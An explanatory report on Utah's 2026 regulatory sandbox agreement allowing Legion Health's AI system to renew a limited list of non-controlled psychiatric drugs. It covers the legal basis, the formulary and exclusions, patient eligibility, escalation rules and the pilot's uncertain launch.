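# How Utah Authorized and Monitors Legion Health's AI Psychiatric Prescription Refills

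## What did Utah allow Legion Health to do, and has it started?

In March 2026, Utah signed an agreement with Legion Health, an online psychiatry clinic, letting it use an AI system to renew prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs. These are maintenance medications, which people take long term to keep a condition stable, and most of them treat depression or anxiety. None is a controlled substance, the legal class of drugs that carry a risk of misuse. The system may renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. It may not diagnose patients, start or switch drugs, or change doses, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026).

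The permission lasts 12 months and comes in stages. For the first 250 requests, a licensed clinician must check each case before anything goes to the pharmacy. The system may send renewals without that check only after this first stage.

Legion does not appear to have used the permission yet. Constantin (2026) reported in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah* that, as of 2 December 2026, the company still planned to launch the Utah pilot by the end of the year. Rules for the service have been published, but so far no results have.

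### What a renewal is

A prescription in the United States often covers a first supply of a drug and a set number of refills. For example, a psychiatrist might prescribe a month's supply of the antidepressant sertraline with five refills. For the next five months, the pharmacist can refill the prescription based on the psychiatrist's original decision. By the seventh month the refills have run out, and somebody has to authorize more.

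That new authorization, for the same drug at the same dose, is a renewal, though Utah's officials, Legion and most of the press call it a refill. "Refill" suggests the pharmacy's part of the work, but a renewal involves a clinical judgment, however quick, that the patient should keep taking the drug and that nothing since the last prescription has made it unsafe or pointless. Utah has agreed to let software make that judgment for a limited group of patients.

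Renewing a prescription often takes a clinician little work if they know the patient. Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah School of Medicine, told Hart in The Verge's *Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs* that he thought most psychiatrists would renew an established patient's prescription without an appointment or a charge, unless they were worried about the patient or the drug carried a meaningful risk. When Kious does see patients, he also pays attention to what they leave unsaid and how they present themselves.

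Legion's founders describe the same moment very differently. In a launch post on the website of Y Combinator, the startup investor that backs them, they wrote that a stable patient can wait days or weeks, have to book and pay for a visit, and then have to follow up with the pharmacy. Neither side offered figures. Both may well be right about different patients, since getting a refill is much easier for someone whose psychiatrist answers messages than for someone whose prescriber has no openings for weeks. How useful the service could be depends a good deal on how many people in Utah are in the second group.

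The patient starts the renewal request, which takes minutes, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page for the pilot. The patient learns that AI is involved, proves who they are and that they have a prescription, and answers a few targeted questions about how they are doing. If the answers raise no concern, the renewal goes to the pharmacy; otherwise, the system escalates the request to a human clinician. The patient can also ask for a human at any time. Legion planned to charge $19 a month, Hart reported in April.

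### The company and the agencies

Former Princeton roommates founded Legion Health in 2021, and the company is based in San Francisco. Yash Patel, the chief executive, used to analyze Medicare and Medicaid payment policy at the Congressional Budget Office. Daniel Wilson, the chief technology officer, came from Microsoft, and Arthur MacWaters, the president, came from McKinsey. Pennic (2026) reported in *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform* that the business began as a virtual clinic in Texas, which now runs on Legion's own software, Northstar. Northstar handles records, scheduling, insurance checks and coordination with pharmacies.

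Constantin says the Texas clinic has treated nearly 10,000 patients. That figure refers to people treated in Texas, not to prescriptions renewed by an AI system.

The founders want to go well beyond renewals. Their Y Combinator post describes three stages, starting with a clinic where AI does the administrative work, then AI-led care that clinicians supervise, and finally "fully autonomous care" in narrow areas of treatment. They picked renewals as the first step because the task is repetitive and tightly limited. They argue that if AI cannot do this safely, talk of autonomous care is mostly theory.

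Two state agencies had to agree. One of them, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP), is part of Utah's Department of Commerce. The Legislature created it in May 2024 to study how people use AI in the state, recommend changes in the law, and negotiate temporary exceptions for particular products. According to OAIP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the relevant field must also sign each exception.

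For Legion, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL), which licenses Utah's health professionals and enforces the rules on how they practice. DOPL would normally be the agency to act against a company that let software authorize prescriptions, so its consent gives the agreement practical force.

The two agencies work together through a program called the AI Learning Laboratory. Officials also call it a regulatory sandbox, meaning that a company tries out a product under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. The contract is a regulatory mitigation agreement, in which Utah suspends or adjusts named state rules for one company's AI product, for a limited time and on conditions. In its summary of the Legion agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy presents the 12 months as a way to collect evidence before the state makes any permanent change to its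 law. As a reason for choosing psychiatry, the office cites the official shortage of mental health providers in most Utah counties and its estimate that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to care.

Legion was the second company to get this kind of permission. The first was Doctronic, whose AI system began renewing prescriptions in January 2026, mainly for chronic conditions in primary care. On 6 October 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more health pilots in Utah's program.

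### From the signature to the planned launch

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March | Utah and Legion sign the agreement | TechRepublic |
| 27 March | The New York Post runs a story, which Legion's founders link to as their press release | Y Combinator |
| Around the start of April | Utah posts the agreement online | TechRepublic |
| 3 April | The Verge reports that the program will start at some point in April; Legion has only a waitlist open | Hart |
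| 2 December | Legion announces $17 million in new funding and plans to launch in Utah by the end of the year | Constantin |

Utah made the agreement in March, although much of the early coverage appeared in April. OECD's *Utah Approves AI Chatbot to Renew Psychiatric Medication Prescriptions* (2026), an entry in that organization's monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is dated 3 April, the same day as Hart's article. By then the agreement was about two weeks old and the announcement had been out for a week. People expected the service to start in April, but no public evidence shows that it did.

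"The March 2026 agreement" is a more accurate name than "approval" because OAIP states that signing an agreement is neither an endorsement nor an approval of a company's technology. Utah agreed only that it would not enforce certain rules against Legion for a limited time, provided that Legion keeps to the conditions.

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, an agreement can take effect immediately or on a later date, after which the company may deploy its product. The procedure contains no deadline for deployment, so a company could launch several months after signing without breaking the terms.

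### Was the service already running in the spring?

Some writing from the spring gives the impression that the program had already started. The headline on Hart's article describes chatbots as "now prescribing" psychiatric drugs, although the article makes clear that the program had yet to begin. The founders' Y Combinator post goes further, with a section titled "What we launched". It describes the Utah agreement as the first time Legion's AI can carry out a real clinical task "in production", the software industry's term for a system in actual use.

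The same post, however, contains two invitations to join a waitlist and doesn't report any renewals or patients. The founders wrote that they were now launching "Phase 2", meaning the second stage of their own business plan, AI-led care under supervision. This could be mistaken for phase 2 of the agreement with Utah, in which clinicians review cases only after the prescription has gone out. Legion cannot reach that phase until clinicians have checked 250 requests in advance and agreed with the AI system on more than 98% of them, and the post gives no sign that they had checked any.

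Legion's statement of 2 December is the best evidence on the question because it is recent and comes from the company. It appeared in a press release about Legion's $17 million Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital after its seed money. Nava Ventures led the round. Y Combinator and Alumni Ventures also invested, as did existing investors, including founders of health companies such as Modern Health and Everlywell. Legion has now raised more than $23 million and intends to use the new money to expand to more states.

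Legion described the Utah pilot as a plan while announcing a funding round, when it had every reason to mention a working product. That makes it unlikely that the service had been renewing prescriptions since April. The spring "launch" most likely consisted of a signed agreement, a publicity campaign and a waitlist. The company's language has also become slightly more modest. In the title of its spring post, Legion promised "fully AI-powered" prescriptions, while in its December release it announced a pilot for "AI-assisted" renewals. The newer phrase better fits the first phase, in which a clinician must review each renewal before it goes out.

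Pennic's later report, published on 4 December, gives no evidence that Legion launched the service in the two days after its own announcement. Pennic wrote that Legion is "operating under" the agreement and that the pilot "supports" renewals for stable patients, but these present-tense phrases describe the agreement's terms. The article has no start date, no count of Utah patients and no figures on how often clinicians agreed with the system.

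OAIP's page for the Legion pilot also listed no launch date or patient numbers as of May 2026. By comparison, when Doctronic's tool had been live for about three months, the state posted a status note in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, confirming that the tool was in use and that the office had received two monthly reports. A similar note about Legion, or a first monthly report with a count of renewals, would be good evidence that the pilot had begun.

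In the spring, Legion promised a service "nationwide 2026" on its refill website, Hart reported, and MacWaters had suggested that it would reach every state very quickly. By early December, the service had not opened even in Utah, the only state that had agreed to it, and neither Constantin nor Pennic gave a reason for the delay. If the 12 months of permission run from the March signature, a launch in the last days of December would leave Legion less than three months to operate.

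## How can Utah set aside its prescribing rules, and for how long?

DOPL has promised not to enforce some of Utah's prescribing rules against Legion for 12 months while the company's AI system renews prescriptions under the agreement. The rules themselves have not changed. If the 12 months began when the parties signed, the promise expires in mid-March 2027 unless the state extends it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that an agreement covers one named company, one product and one set of tasks, and does not license an AI company to practice a regulated profession. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) calls the agreement a "licensing waiver", which is close but could wrongly suggest that Utah gave the software a license.

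### The 2024 act and its 2026 amendments

The state's power to make these agreements comes from Utah's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (S.B. 149, 2024), which also created OAIP. The office used this power before any company asked to renew prescriptions. The National Law Review reported that in 2024 and 2025 the office signed agreements with ElizaChat, for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers, and with Dentacor, for help diagnosing certain dental conditions.

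The Legislature has since amended the act through H.B. 320, *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026). The governor signed the bill on 18 March 2026, according to the Better Utah Institute, and it took effect on 6 May, about seven weeks after Legion's agreement. It renumbered the relevant sections of the Utah Code and changed several of them, so the current code differs somewhat from the law under which Utah and Legion signed.

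| Subject | When Legion signed | Since 6 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to make agreements | § 13-72-302 | § 13-72-401 |
| Who must join OAIP in the agreement | Relevant agencies | Heads of relevant agencies or other public bodies |
| What the agreement must specify | Limits on use, safeguards and the relief | The same, plus disclosures to consumers and reporting for audits |
| Eligibility of the company | § 13-72-303 | § 13-72-402 |
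| Length | § 13-72-305: 12 months, with one 12-month extension | § 13-72-403: 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions |

The amendments also gave permissions like Legion's a clearer legal basis. In March, the act's definition of regulatory mitigation listed when a company might owe restitution to users, how long it had to fix a violation before penalties, any reduction in fines, and other terms tailored to the technology. Nothing on that list plainly allowed a company to do what a rule forbids. OAIP's authority to grant a full exemption depended on the catch-all last item and on a clause that kept participants subject to every requirement their agreement did not expressly waive or modify. That clause can reasonably be read to imply that an agreement can waive some requirements, though a lawyer could have disputed that reading. The new definition removes most of the doubt because it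 covers agreements that let a company use AI despite a law or rule that might impede it.

The 2024 act required OAIP to make formal rules on how companies apply, what they pay, how the office accepts or removes them, and how they must handle data. Justia's *Artificial Intelligence Learning Laboratory Program* shows that the office had adopted a rule by September 2024, with separate sections on applications, participation, agreements and extensions. H.B. 320 dropped those specific requirements, although OAIP must still make rules on disclosures, reporting and extensions. More of the detail therefore depends on the contract the office negotiates with each company, rather than on public rules.

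### From a first conversation to a signed contract

To qualify, a company must meet five tests in the act. It must have the technical skill to run the product responsibly and enough money to meet its obligations. The product must offer potentially substantial consumer benefits that "may outweigh" the risks of relaxed enforcement. The company must also have an effective plan to monitor and reduce those risks, and the trial must be suitably limited in scale, scope and duration.

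These tests are forward-looking, so a company can enter the program without first proving that its product is safe in ordinary use. Requiring that evidence up front would be odd, because the program is meant to collect it. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the conditions in the contract.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy currently describes eight steps for health applications:

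1. The office and the company have an informal conversation.
2. The company submits a short proposal of 2 to 10 pages.
3. Staff discuss it with the company, and the office brings in the agencies that regulate the field.
4. The company submits an extended proposal, typically 20 to 50 pages, on the product's clinical scope, its technology and the plan for managing risk. Staff read it first and then send it to outside reviewers.
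5. The office and the company go over the reviewers' findings, and the company may have to revise the proposal.
6. The company demonstrates the product and hands over its customer agreement, privacy policy and insurance policy. Staff can also "red-team" the product, which means deliberately trying to make it fail.
7. The two sides negotiate the contract.
8. They sign it.

A company can be approved without a perfect score. OAIP says it generally accepts concrete commitments to add a feature or safeguard later, and it will consider an explanation of why a safeguard would not work for the product. Some of the protections in a proposal may therefore not yet be in place at signing.

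The finished contract has a main body and at least two attachments. Schedule A lists the rules from which the company gets relief. Schedule B is the company's extended proposal, minus any confidential material, which becomes binding as part of the contract. Doctronic's contract, which predates Legion's by about five months, had the same structure and required the company to follow the safety protocols in its proposal.

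With DOPL's consent, OAIP can set a rule aside, but only the Legislature or DOPL, through its own rulemaking, can rewrite it. The older version of the act, which applied to Legion, already required the relevant agencies to be parties to the agreement. H.B. 320 specifies that the agency's head must take part. This changed nothing for Doctronic, whose contract already had a signature line for DOPL's director, Mark Steinagel.

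### How much of today's clinical review existed in March?

OAIP now says publicly that clinical proposals go through a four-step review. First, staff check the request's scope and risks. Second, independent clinicians and a panel called the Clinical AI Advisory Network assess the proposal. Third, a working group of Utah's Medical Licensing Board gives its views. Finally, the company revises the proposal, often several times.

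Legion's proposal cannot have passed through all four steps, because the board's working group did not exist yet. The proposal probably went through some review by outside clinicians, staff checks and revisions, but the public evidence for this is general and includes little about Legion.

The working group must have been created at least three months after the Legion agreement. On 20 April, a month after Legion signed, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after that system was live. Steinagel and Zach Boyd, OAIP's director, replied the next day that they looked forward to involving the board more in vetting future pilots. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 18 June record members still discussing whether to create a working group, and the chair asking whether the board had the authority to propose one.

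The Utah Medical Board's minutes show that Boyd and a colleague attended its meeting on 19 March, within days of Legion signing its agreement. Even if they mentioned the agreement, it was too late for the board to do much about its terms.

In the Utah Department of Commerce's reply to the board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), Steinagel and Boyd wrote that OAIP consults practicing specialists in the field, public health experts and regulators on any health agreement. They presented this as established practice only five weeks after Legion signed, so it very likely applied to Legion too. Their example was the Doctronic pilot, which several medical professionals had reviewed. The reviewers suggested a large number of changes, and many of these went into the final version. The letter has no similar account of who reviewed Legion's proposal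 or what they changed.

It is harder to say whether the advisory network played a part. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network* lists 21 members, including physicians, researchers, a health care attorney and a state legislator, but gives no founding date. A shorter list appears in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, which also cover early data from Doctronic, so the network may have formed before or after March. In any case, its role is advisory, so OAIP can go ahead with a pilot that members dislike as long as the licensing agency agrees.

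In its *Call for Reviewers* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) announced that it was "establishing" a roster of volunteer health professionals to review proposals. Reviewers get a proposal of 20 to 50 pages and have about a week to assess its clinical safety and possible benefits, usually by talking to a member of the office's staff. Written comments are optional, and the office keeps reviewers' names confidential unless they ask for credit.

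Busy clinicians are more likely to help if the job is short, and anonymity protects them from pressure by companies. But the public cannot tell whether a psychiatrist read Legion's proposal or thought its safeguards were adequate. The workload is also growing. The slides include a request for the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

OAIP has also said that third-party evaluators will vet new proposals on clinical and technical grounds "moving forward". That wording means the vetting is a reform for later applicants and that Legion did not have to pass it.

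### What DOPL agreed not to enforce

OAIP's public summary describes Legion's relief only as a waiver of specific DOPL enforcement actions over the use of AI to authorize telehealth renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* shows in detail how Utah writes such a waiver. It still has "draft" in its title, but it carries signatures from 23 and 24 October 2025. Legion's own schedule may name different rules or set different conditions.

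Doctronic's contract first gives it relief from the rule against unlicensed practice. Utah law defines certain acts by "any person" as unlawful conduct, according to the text on Counsel Stack, an online legal database. One such act is practicing a licensed profession without a license. A company whose software decides whether a patient should keep taking a drug risks falling under that definition. The contract lets Doctronic's AI system tell a Utah-licensed pharmacist to renew a resident's prescription once the system has verified the prescription, and DOPL agrees not to treat this as unlawful conduct.

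Next comes telehealth. Under the statute, also on Counsel Stack, a provider who treats patients remotely must act within the scope of a license, meet the same standards of practice as in a traditional setting, and establish a relationship with any patient who is new to them. Much of this assumes a human provider. The contract deals with the mismatch duty by duty:

- The AI system counts as having met the duties to establish a relationship with the patient and to document the patient's history and symptoms if it follows the clinical workflow in Doctronic's proposal.
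- It counts as having met a duty concerning referrals if it follows the proposal's rules for escalation.
- It does not have to create medical records and make them available to the patient, as a telehealth provider normally must.

The exceptions leave in place the requirement to meet the same standards of practice as in traditional settings. On paper, then, Utah kept the same standard of care for Doctronic's software, but accepted an agreed procedure as proof that the software had met parts of it.

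Doctronic's contract also protects the clinicians whose names appear on the prescriptions, who would otherwise have good reason to worry about unprofessional conduct. Under Utah's code for licensed professions, such conduct includes issuing a prescription without first getting enough information to establish a diagnosis and identify contraindications (reasons a treatment could harm the patient). Once the AI system can send renewals without sign-off on each one, a physician may be the prescriber of record for a patient whose case they have never looked at.

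DOPL therefore agrees not to enforce several provisions on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against those clinicians, including provisions in the separate practice acts for physicians, nurses, psychologists and other professions. The protection covers only clinicians who rely on the AI system solely by being the named prescriber and who do not interact directly with the patient or another health care provider, so the least involved clinicians get the broadest protection. A physician who calls to ask about a side effect is subject to the ordinary rules for that conversation, which makes legal sense because the physician is then practicing medicine in the usual way.

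That provision fits poorly with OAIP's public assurance that the licensing standards for clinicians in these pilots are "untouched". The standards remain in the code, and DOPL has only promised not to act on them in defined circumstances, but that distinction would be little comfort to a patient who wants DOPL to discipline the prescriber. If Legion's contract includes the same protection, OAIP's description is too reassuring for Legion as well.

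Doctronic's waiver covers only renewals of drugs on the company's formulary. It lasts only while the company complies with its contract, and DOPL can still act on any other misconduct. Because the waiver binds only DOPL, patients keep their legal remedies and federal law still applies. According to OAIP's summary, Legion's agreement also leaves liability in place.

### When does Legion's year end?

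Doctronic's 12 months began on the date the parties signed the contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) has applied the clause that way, dating the pilot from October 2025 to October 2026 in its answers to the public. The service began in January 2026, so more than two months of the year had passed before Doctronic renewed a prescription.

Legion's start date is less certain. OAIP's summary and TechRepublic's account of the full agreement both give a 12-month term, but not the day it starts. OAIP's procedure allows an agreement to take effect on a later date, so Legion could have negotiated one. The office lists changes it has made to Doctronic's contract but none to Legion's, so a later postponement is unlikely, though the list may be incomplete.

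Legion's initial period most likely began in mid-March 2026. The same two agencies signed both contracts within five months of each other and had little reason to write a different clause, especially since everyone expected Legion to launch in April. The act caps the initial period at 12 months and has no provision for pausing it if a company falls behind.

On that reading, a launch on 31 December would leave Legion about ten and a half weeks. To reach monthly sampling in that time, it would have to collect 250 requests that clinicians review in advance and another 1,000 that they review afterwards. That is almost 120 requests a week from the first day, assuming no delays from slow sign-ups or the state's decisions between phases. Legion may manage it, but a new paid service in a single state seems more likely to spend its first weeks, and perhaps the whole remaining term, in the early phases.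 The initial year would then produce some evidence on how well the AI system agrees with clinicians who check every case, but little or none on how it performs when they check only a sample.

### One extension or two?

When Legion signed, the law let a participant ask once for a 12-month extension, at least 30 days before the first 12 months ended. Counsel Stack's *Program extension* (2026) preserves the old wording, and Doctronic's contract repeats the one-extension limit. Since 6 May, OAIP has been able to grant up to two extensions.

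The newer rule most likely applies to Legion. H.B. 320 covers extensions of "any" regulatory mitigation agreement, with no exception for agreements Utah had already signed. Legion cannot have needed an extension before the bill took effect, and any request it makes now will fall under the current law. OAIP's answers on prescription pilots, which name Legion, also give the limit as two.

Legion and the state might still need to amend their agreement before a second extension. If it has the same clause as Doctronic's, it lets the company request one extension. Amending it should not be difficult if both sides want to continue, since Doctronic's contract allows written amendments. Whether a second extension is allowed would not matter until 2028, because Legion can request a first under either version of the law. With two extensions and a start in mid-March 2026, the pilot could run until mid-March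 2029.

An extension is not automatic, and Legion would have to request one by mid-February 2027. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) also expects companies to submit an annual report around the same time, by the end of the eleventh month, with their reasons for wanting more time. After a launch at the end of December, Legion would have only about six weeks of results to report. OAIP would then have to decide before the term expired. It could treat the short record as a reason to let the trial run properly, or as a reason to ask why Legion had used so little of its year. The act requires OAIP to make rules with criteria for extensions, but does not specify how to weigh a short record.

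### Ending the agreement early

The Utah Legislature's act lets OAIP end an agreement at any time and for any reason, so Legion's could end before the year is up. The act gives the company no property right or license to remain in the program. A professional license normally counts as property, which a state cannot take away without due process, but Legion has no comparable claim to its place. If Legion breaks the law or the terms of its agreement, OAIP may remove it immediately, and the company then faces the usual civil and criminal penalties.

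Doctronic's contract also lets the company end the agreement at any time. No matter who ends it, the prescribing rules then apply as they did before.

OAIP's disclaimer that it has not endorsed Legion restates a rule in the same act, and the office could not negotiate that rule away. Utah reinforced the rule in its contract with Doctronic, which barred the company from mentioning the agreement in advertising, media or promotional materials without the office's written approval. If Legion accepted the same term, it would have needed that approval for its publicity campaign in March.

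## Which refills may the AI approve, and which must go to a person?

Legion's AI system may renew about 15 common psychiatric drugs, most of them antidepressants, for stable patients in Utah. All other requests must go to a human clinician, as must any request where the patient's answers contain a warning sign. Constantin reported on 2 December that Legion had yet to launch the pilot, so these limits had not yet been used in practice.

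### The drugs on the formulary

TechRepublic's account of the full agreement named the following drugs. SR, XL and XR mark slow-release forms.

| Class | Drugs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| SSRIs (selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors) | Fluoxetine, sertraline, escitalopram, citalopram, paroxetine | Depression and anxiety disorders |
| SNRIs (serotonin-norepinephrine reuptake inhibitors) | Venlafaxine XR, desvenlafaxine, duloxetine | Depression and, for some of them, anxiety; duloxetine also treats nerve pain |
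| Norepinephrine-dopamine reuptake inhibitor | Bupropion SR, bupropion XL | Depression; also helps people stop smoking |
| Other antidepressants | Trazodone, mirtazapine | Depression; doctors often prescribe trazodone for sleep |
| Non-sedative anti-anxiety drug | Buspirone | Anxiety |
| Antihistamine | Hydroxyzine | Anxiety and itching |

That makes 13 drugs, or 14 entries if the two forms of bupropion count separately. Hart reported 15. TechRepublic introduced its list with "including", so it may have left one out. Any missing entry could be another drug or a second form of one already named. Hydroxyzine, for instance, comes as two salts.

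The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (OAIP) says formularies in its refill pilots range from "roughly 20" drugs to roughly 200. That range also covers Doctronic and a third company, August AI, and the lower figure may be a loose rounding. Hart's count of 15 is the only exact figure for Legion, so it is the best available. Press reports name 14 of the entries. Patients who take a less common antidepressant can check the signed agreement, which OAIP says contains the full list.

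Some of these drugs, including bupropion, buspirone, citalopram, duloxetine and escitalopram, also appear in the mental health section of Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*. Y Combinator's *Legion Health* calls Legion the first company ever to get regulatory authorization to let AI prescribe psychiatric medications. Doctronic signed its agreement five months before Legion did, so that claim is wrong unless Doctronic added those drugs later. The founders' launch post claims only that Legion is the first mental health company with such an approval, which is easier to defend.

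### The drugs Utah excluded

The AI system may renew only drugs on Legion's formulary, so Utah didn't strictly need a list of exclusions. But the list limits what anyone could later add to the formulary. Formularies can change, and the state has already removed two drugs from Doctronic's.

As a general rule for all its clinical pilots, OAIP is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer could cause harm that is more serious or harder to undo. The pharmacology of each excluded group shows how that rule applies here.

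- Patients can become dependent on controlled substances, and some sell or share them. As Hart noted, this exclusion rules out many drugs for ADHD.
- Benzodiazepines treat anxiety, and hypnotics are sleeping pills. Many of these drugs cause dependence and are dangerous in combination with alcohol or opioids. Stopping a benzodiazepine suddenly can cause seizures. Most drugs in both groups are controlled substances anyway.
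- Antipsychotics treat schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They can cause weight gain, diabetes and lasting involuntary movements, so a clinician needs to examine the patient from time to time. People who are relapsing into psychosis may also not realize it, which makes their own answers a poor guide.
- Lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, becomes toxic at levels not far above those that work. Patients need regular blood tests, and dehydration or a common painkiller such as ibuprofen can push the level too high.
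- Valproate, which doctors use for mania and epilepsy, can damage the liver and cause serious birth defects.
- Clozapine is an antipsychotic for people with schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. It can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells, so patients need regular blood counts.

Utah also excluded any drug that requires new lab work or an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, before a clinician can safely renew it. This rule is harder to apply than the named exclusions because the need for a test can depend on the patient. Citalopram is on the formulary, but it can disturb the heart's rhythm, especially at high doses. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends ECG monitoring for some people who take it, including some with heart disease. Legion's system can send those patients to a clinician only if it has information about the heart problem.

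Venlafaxine can increase blood pressure, which is checked without laboratory work or an ECG. David Nau, a pharmacy professor at Ohio Northern University, raised a similar issue in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026), saying that Doctronic's system cannot take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but a pharmacist can. For Legion's patients on venlafaxine, the most likely safeguard is the regular clinician visit that the agreement requires.

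### Which patients qualify

Patients must be Utah residents and be in the state when they use the service, according to TechRepublic. States generally regulate medical care based on where the patient is, and DOPL can relax only Utah's rules.

Patients must also be stable. Hart reported that this excludes anyone with a recent change of dose or medication, or a psychiatric hospitalization in the past year. The hospitalization rule is meant to address the risk of suicide, which is especially high in the weeks and months after a patient leaves a psychiatric hospital.

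Neither Hart nor TechRepublic said how many days count as recent under the rule on recent changes. Antidepressants often take several weeks to work fully, so a two-week cutoff would let in people who cannot yet know whether their new dose is helping. A three-month cutoff would keep most of them out.

Finally, patients must check in with a health care provider after 10 refills or six months, whichever comes first. OAIP describes this kind of check-in as an in-person or telehealth visit with a clinician licensed in Utah. Patients who get a month's supply at a time will reach the six-month limit first, so they will need a visit about every six months if they use Legion all year. The 10-refill limit comes first only for patients who get less than about 18 days' supply at a time.

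### Following one request to the pharmacy

Dana, an invented patient, lives in Provo and has taken the same 100 mg of sertraline a day for depression for two years. She has never been in a psychiatric hospital, and she saw her psychiatrist two months ago. Her refills have run out, and she asks Legion for a renewal.

The system must first tell Dana that she is dealing with AI, and she must opt in. She then verifies her identity and proves that she already has a prescription, for example with a photo of the label on her pill bottle. This check also gives Legion the name of her original prescriber, which it can pass on if a pharmacist asks.

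The system then asks Dana about her symptoms, any side effects and how well the sertraline is working. It also asks about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, severe reactions and pregnancy. Dana reports a steady mood, no problems with the drug and no warning signs.

The founders say in their Y Combinator post that this safety review also draws on "medication and chart context", but it is unclear how much of a chart Legion would have for someone like Dana. The clinic has treated its patients in Texas, and a new customer in Utah might provide little more than a photo of a bottle. The label can confirm her drug and dose, but not that she has stayed out of the hospital. Unless Legion gets her records elsewhere, it would have to take her word for that.

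MacWaters, Legion's president, told Hart that the workflow "does not rely on a single self-reported answer to unlock treatment". He cited the limits on drugs and patients, the AI safety screens, the pharmacist's involvement and the option of escalating to a clinician. These all reduce the risk, but several still depend on what the patient reports. Psychiatrists disagree with Legion about how far to trust those reports.

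Dana meets every condition, so the system approves the same drug at the same dose. In phase 1, a clinician must review the renewal before it goes to her pharmacy, but later it can go there directly.

Legion and Doctronic probably both have to clearly identify AI-generated renewals to pharmacists. Drug Topics reported this requirement in an article that does not always separate the two companies' terms, but the article also cites Legion's agreement. Under OAIP's rules for all the refill pilots, Legion must also give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional on its staff.

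Dana's own psychiatrist might not hear about any of this. Nau warned that a patient's usual prescriber would learn of a Doctronic renewal only by actively looking for it, and the same could happen with Legion. If Dana's psychiatrist had been considering slowly reducing her sertraline this year, the AI system would have no obvious way to get that information.

Nau also expects that many patients will learn they have no refills left only when the pharmacy tells them. The pharmacy may then contact the usual prescriber, as it does now, so the patient would not need an AI service. That could keep use of Legion's service low in the first few months.

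### What sends a request to a clinician

The agreement requires the system to escalate a request if it finds any of the following, according to TechRepublic:

- signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm
- signs of mania, or of its milder form, hypomania
- a change related to pregnancy
- severe side effects
- worsening symptoms
- an identity or prescription that does not match

The AI must also escalate requests it isn't permitted to approve, such as one for a higher dose. For all the refill pilots, OAIP also requires escalation when the patient's information conflicts or the clinical situation is more complicated than the agreed thresholds allow.

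A clinician may still approve a refill that the AI escalates. If a patient on paroxetine becomes pregnant, for example, the drug may carry some risk for the baby, but stopping it could bring back serious depression. The AI isn't permitted to decide whether to renew the prescription, but a clinician can weigh the risks with the patient and may renew it.

Patients can ask for a human without giving a reason. Pharmacists can also escalate a renewal, and they may have information that Legion lacks, such as that another doctor has just prescribed tramadol, a painkiller that can interact dangerously with sertraline.

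OAIP says it treats escalation as a sign that a tool is working correctly, and that it writes agreements so that "a company gains nothing by escalating less", but it does not explain how the agreements do this. Legion's planned monthly fee is flat, and every escalated case takes a clinician's time. Unless Legion bills separately for that time, it saves money when the system escalates less. Its Y Combinator profile presents the Utah authorization as a way to collapse "clinical labor costs". Clinicians who review the system's decisions may catch cases it should have escalated, but the financial incentive would remain.

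### How quickly would a clinician respond?

Utah's public pages suggest a very fast response to warning signs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's summary of the agreement says the system will "immediately escalate" a patient who shows signs of suicidality, severe side effects or mania. The office's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* goes further, saying such risks trigger "immediate review by a licensed clinician".

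TechRepublic reported that under the agreement, urgent reviews are only supposed to reach a provider queue within 24 business hours. The system could still stop a renewal immediately and flag it for a clinician, as the state's summary describes, but a promise of immediate review is hard to reconcile with that target. Because the agreement is the text that binds Legion, patients should not count on immediate review.

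Twenty-four business hours can also be much longer than a day. If Legion counts eight-hour working days from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., the target is three working days. An urgent case that came in at 6 p.m. on a Friday could then reach the queue as late as 5 p.m. the following Wednesday, almost five days later, and still meet the target. If Legion counts all 24 hours of each weekday, the deadline would be 6 p.m. on Monday. TechRepublic did not report which definition applies. Under either definition, the clinician might not open the case and contact the patient until some time after it reaches the queue.

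The escalation rule gives a suicidal patient some protection, because the system must not send the renewal on its own and a clinician should eventually see the case. But the 24-hour target does not guarantee a phone call that night, an assessment of how much danger the patient is in, or any help over a weekend. Legion may well respond faster than the target requires, and it could show every such patient a crisis number at once. Still, anyone in immediate danger should call 911, or call or text 988, the national crisis line, without waiting for Legion.

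The wait can also cause problems for patients who are in no danger when they apply. Someone who runs out of paroxetine or venlafaxine can develop dizziness, nausea and anxiety within days. A patient who asks for a renewal with two pills left and then reports a worrying symptom could run out before a clinician reviews the request.

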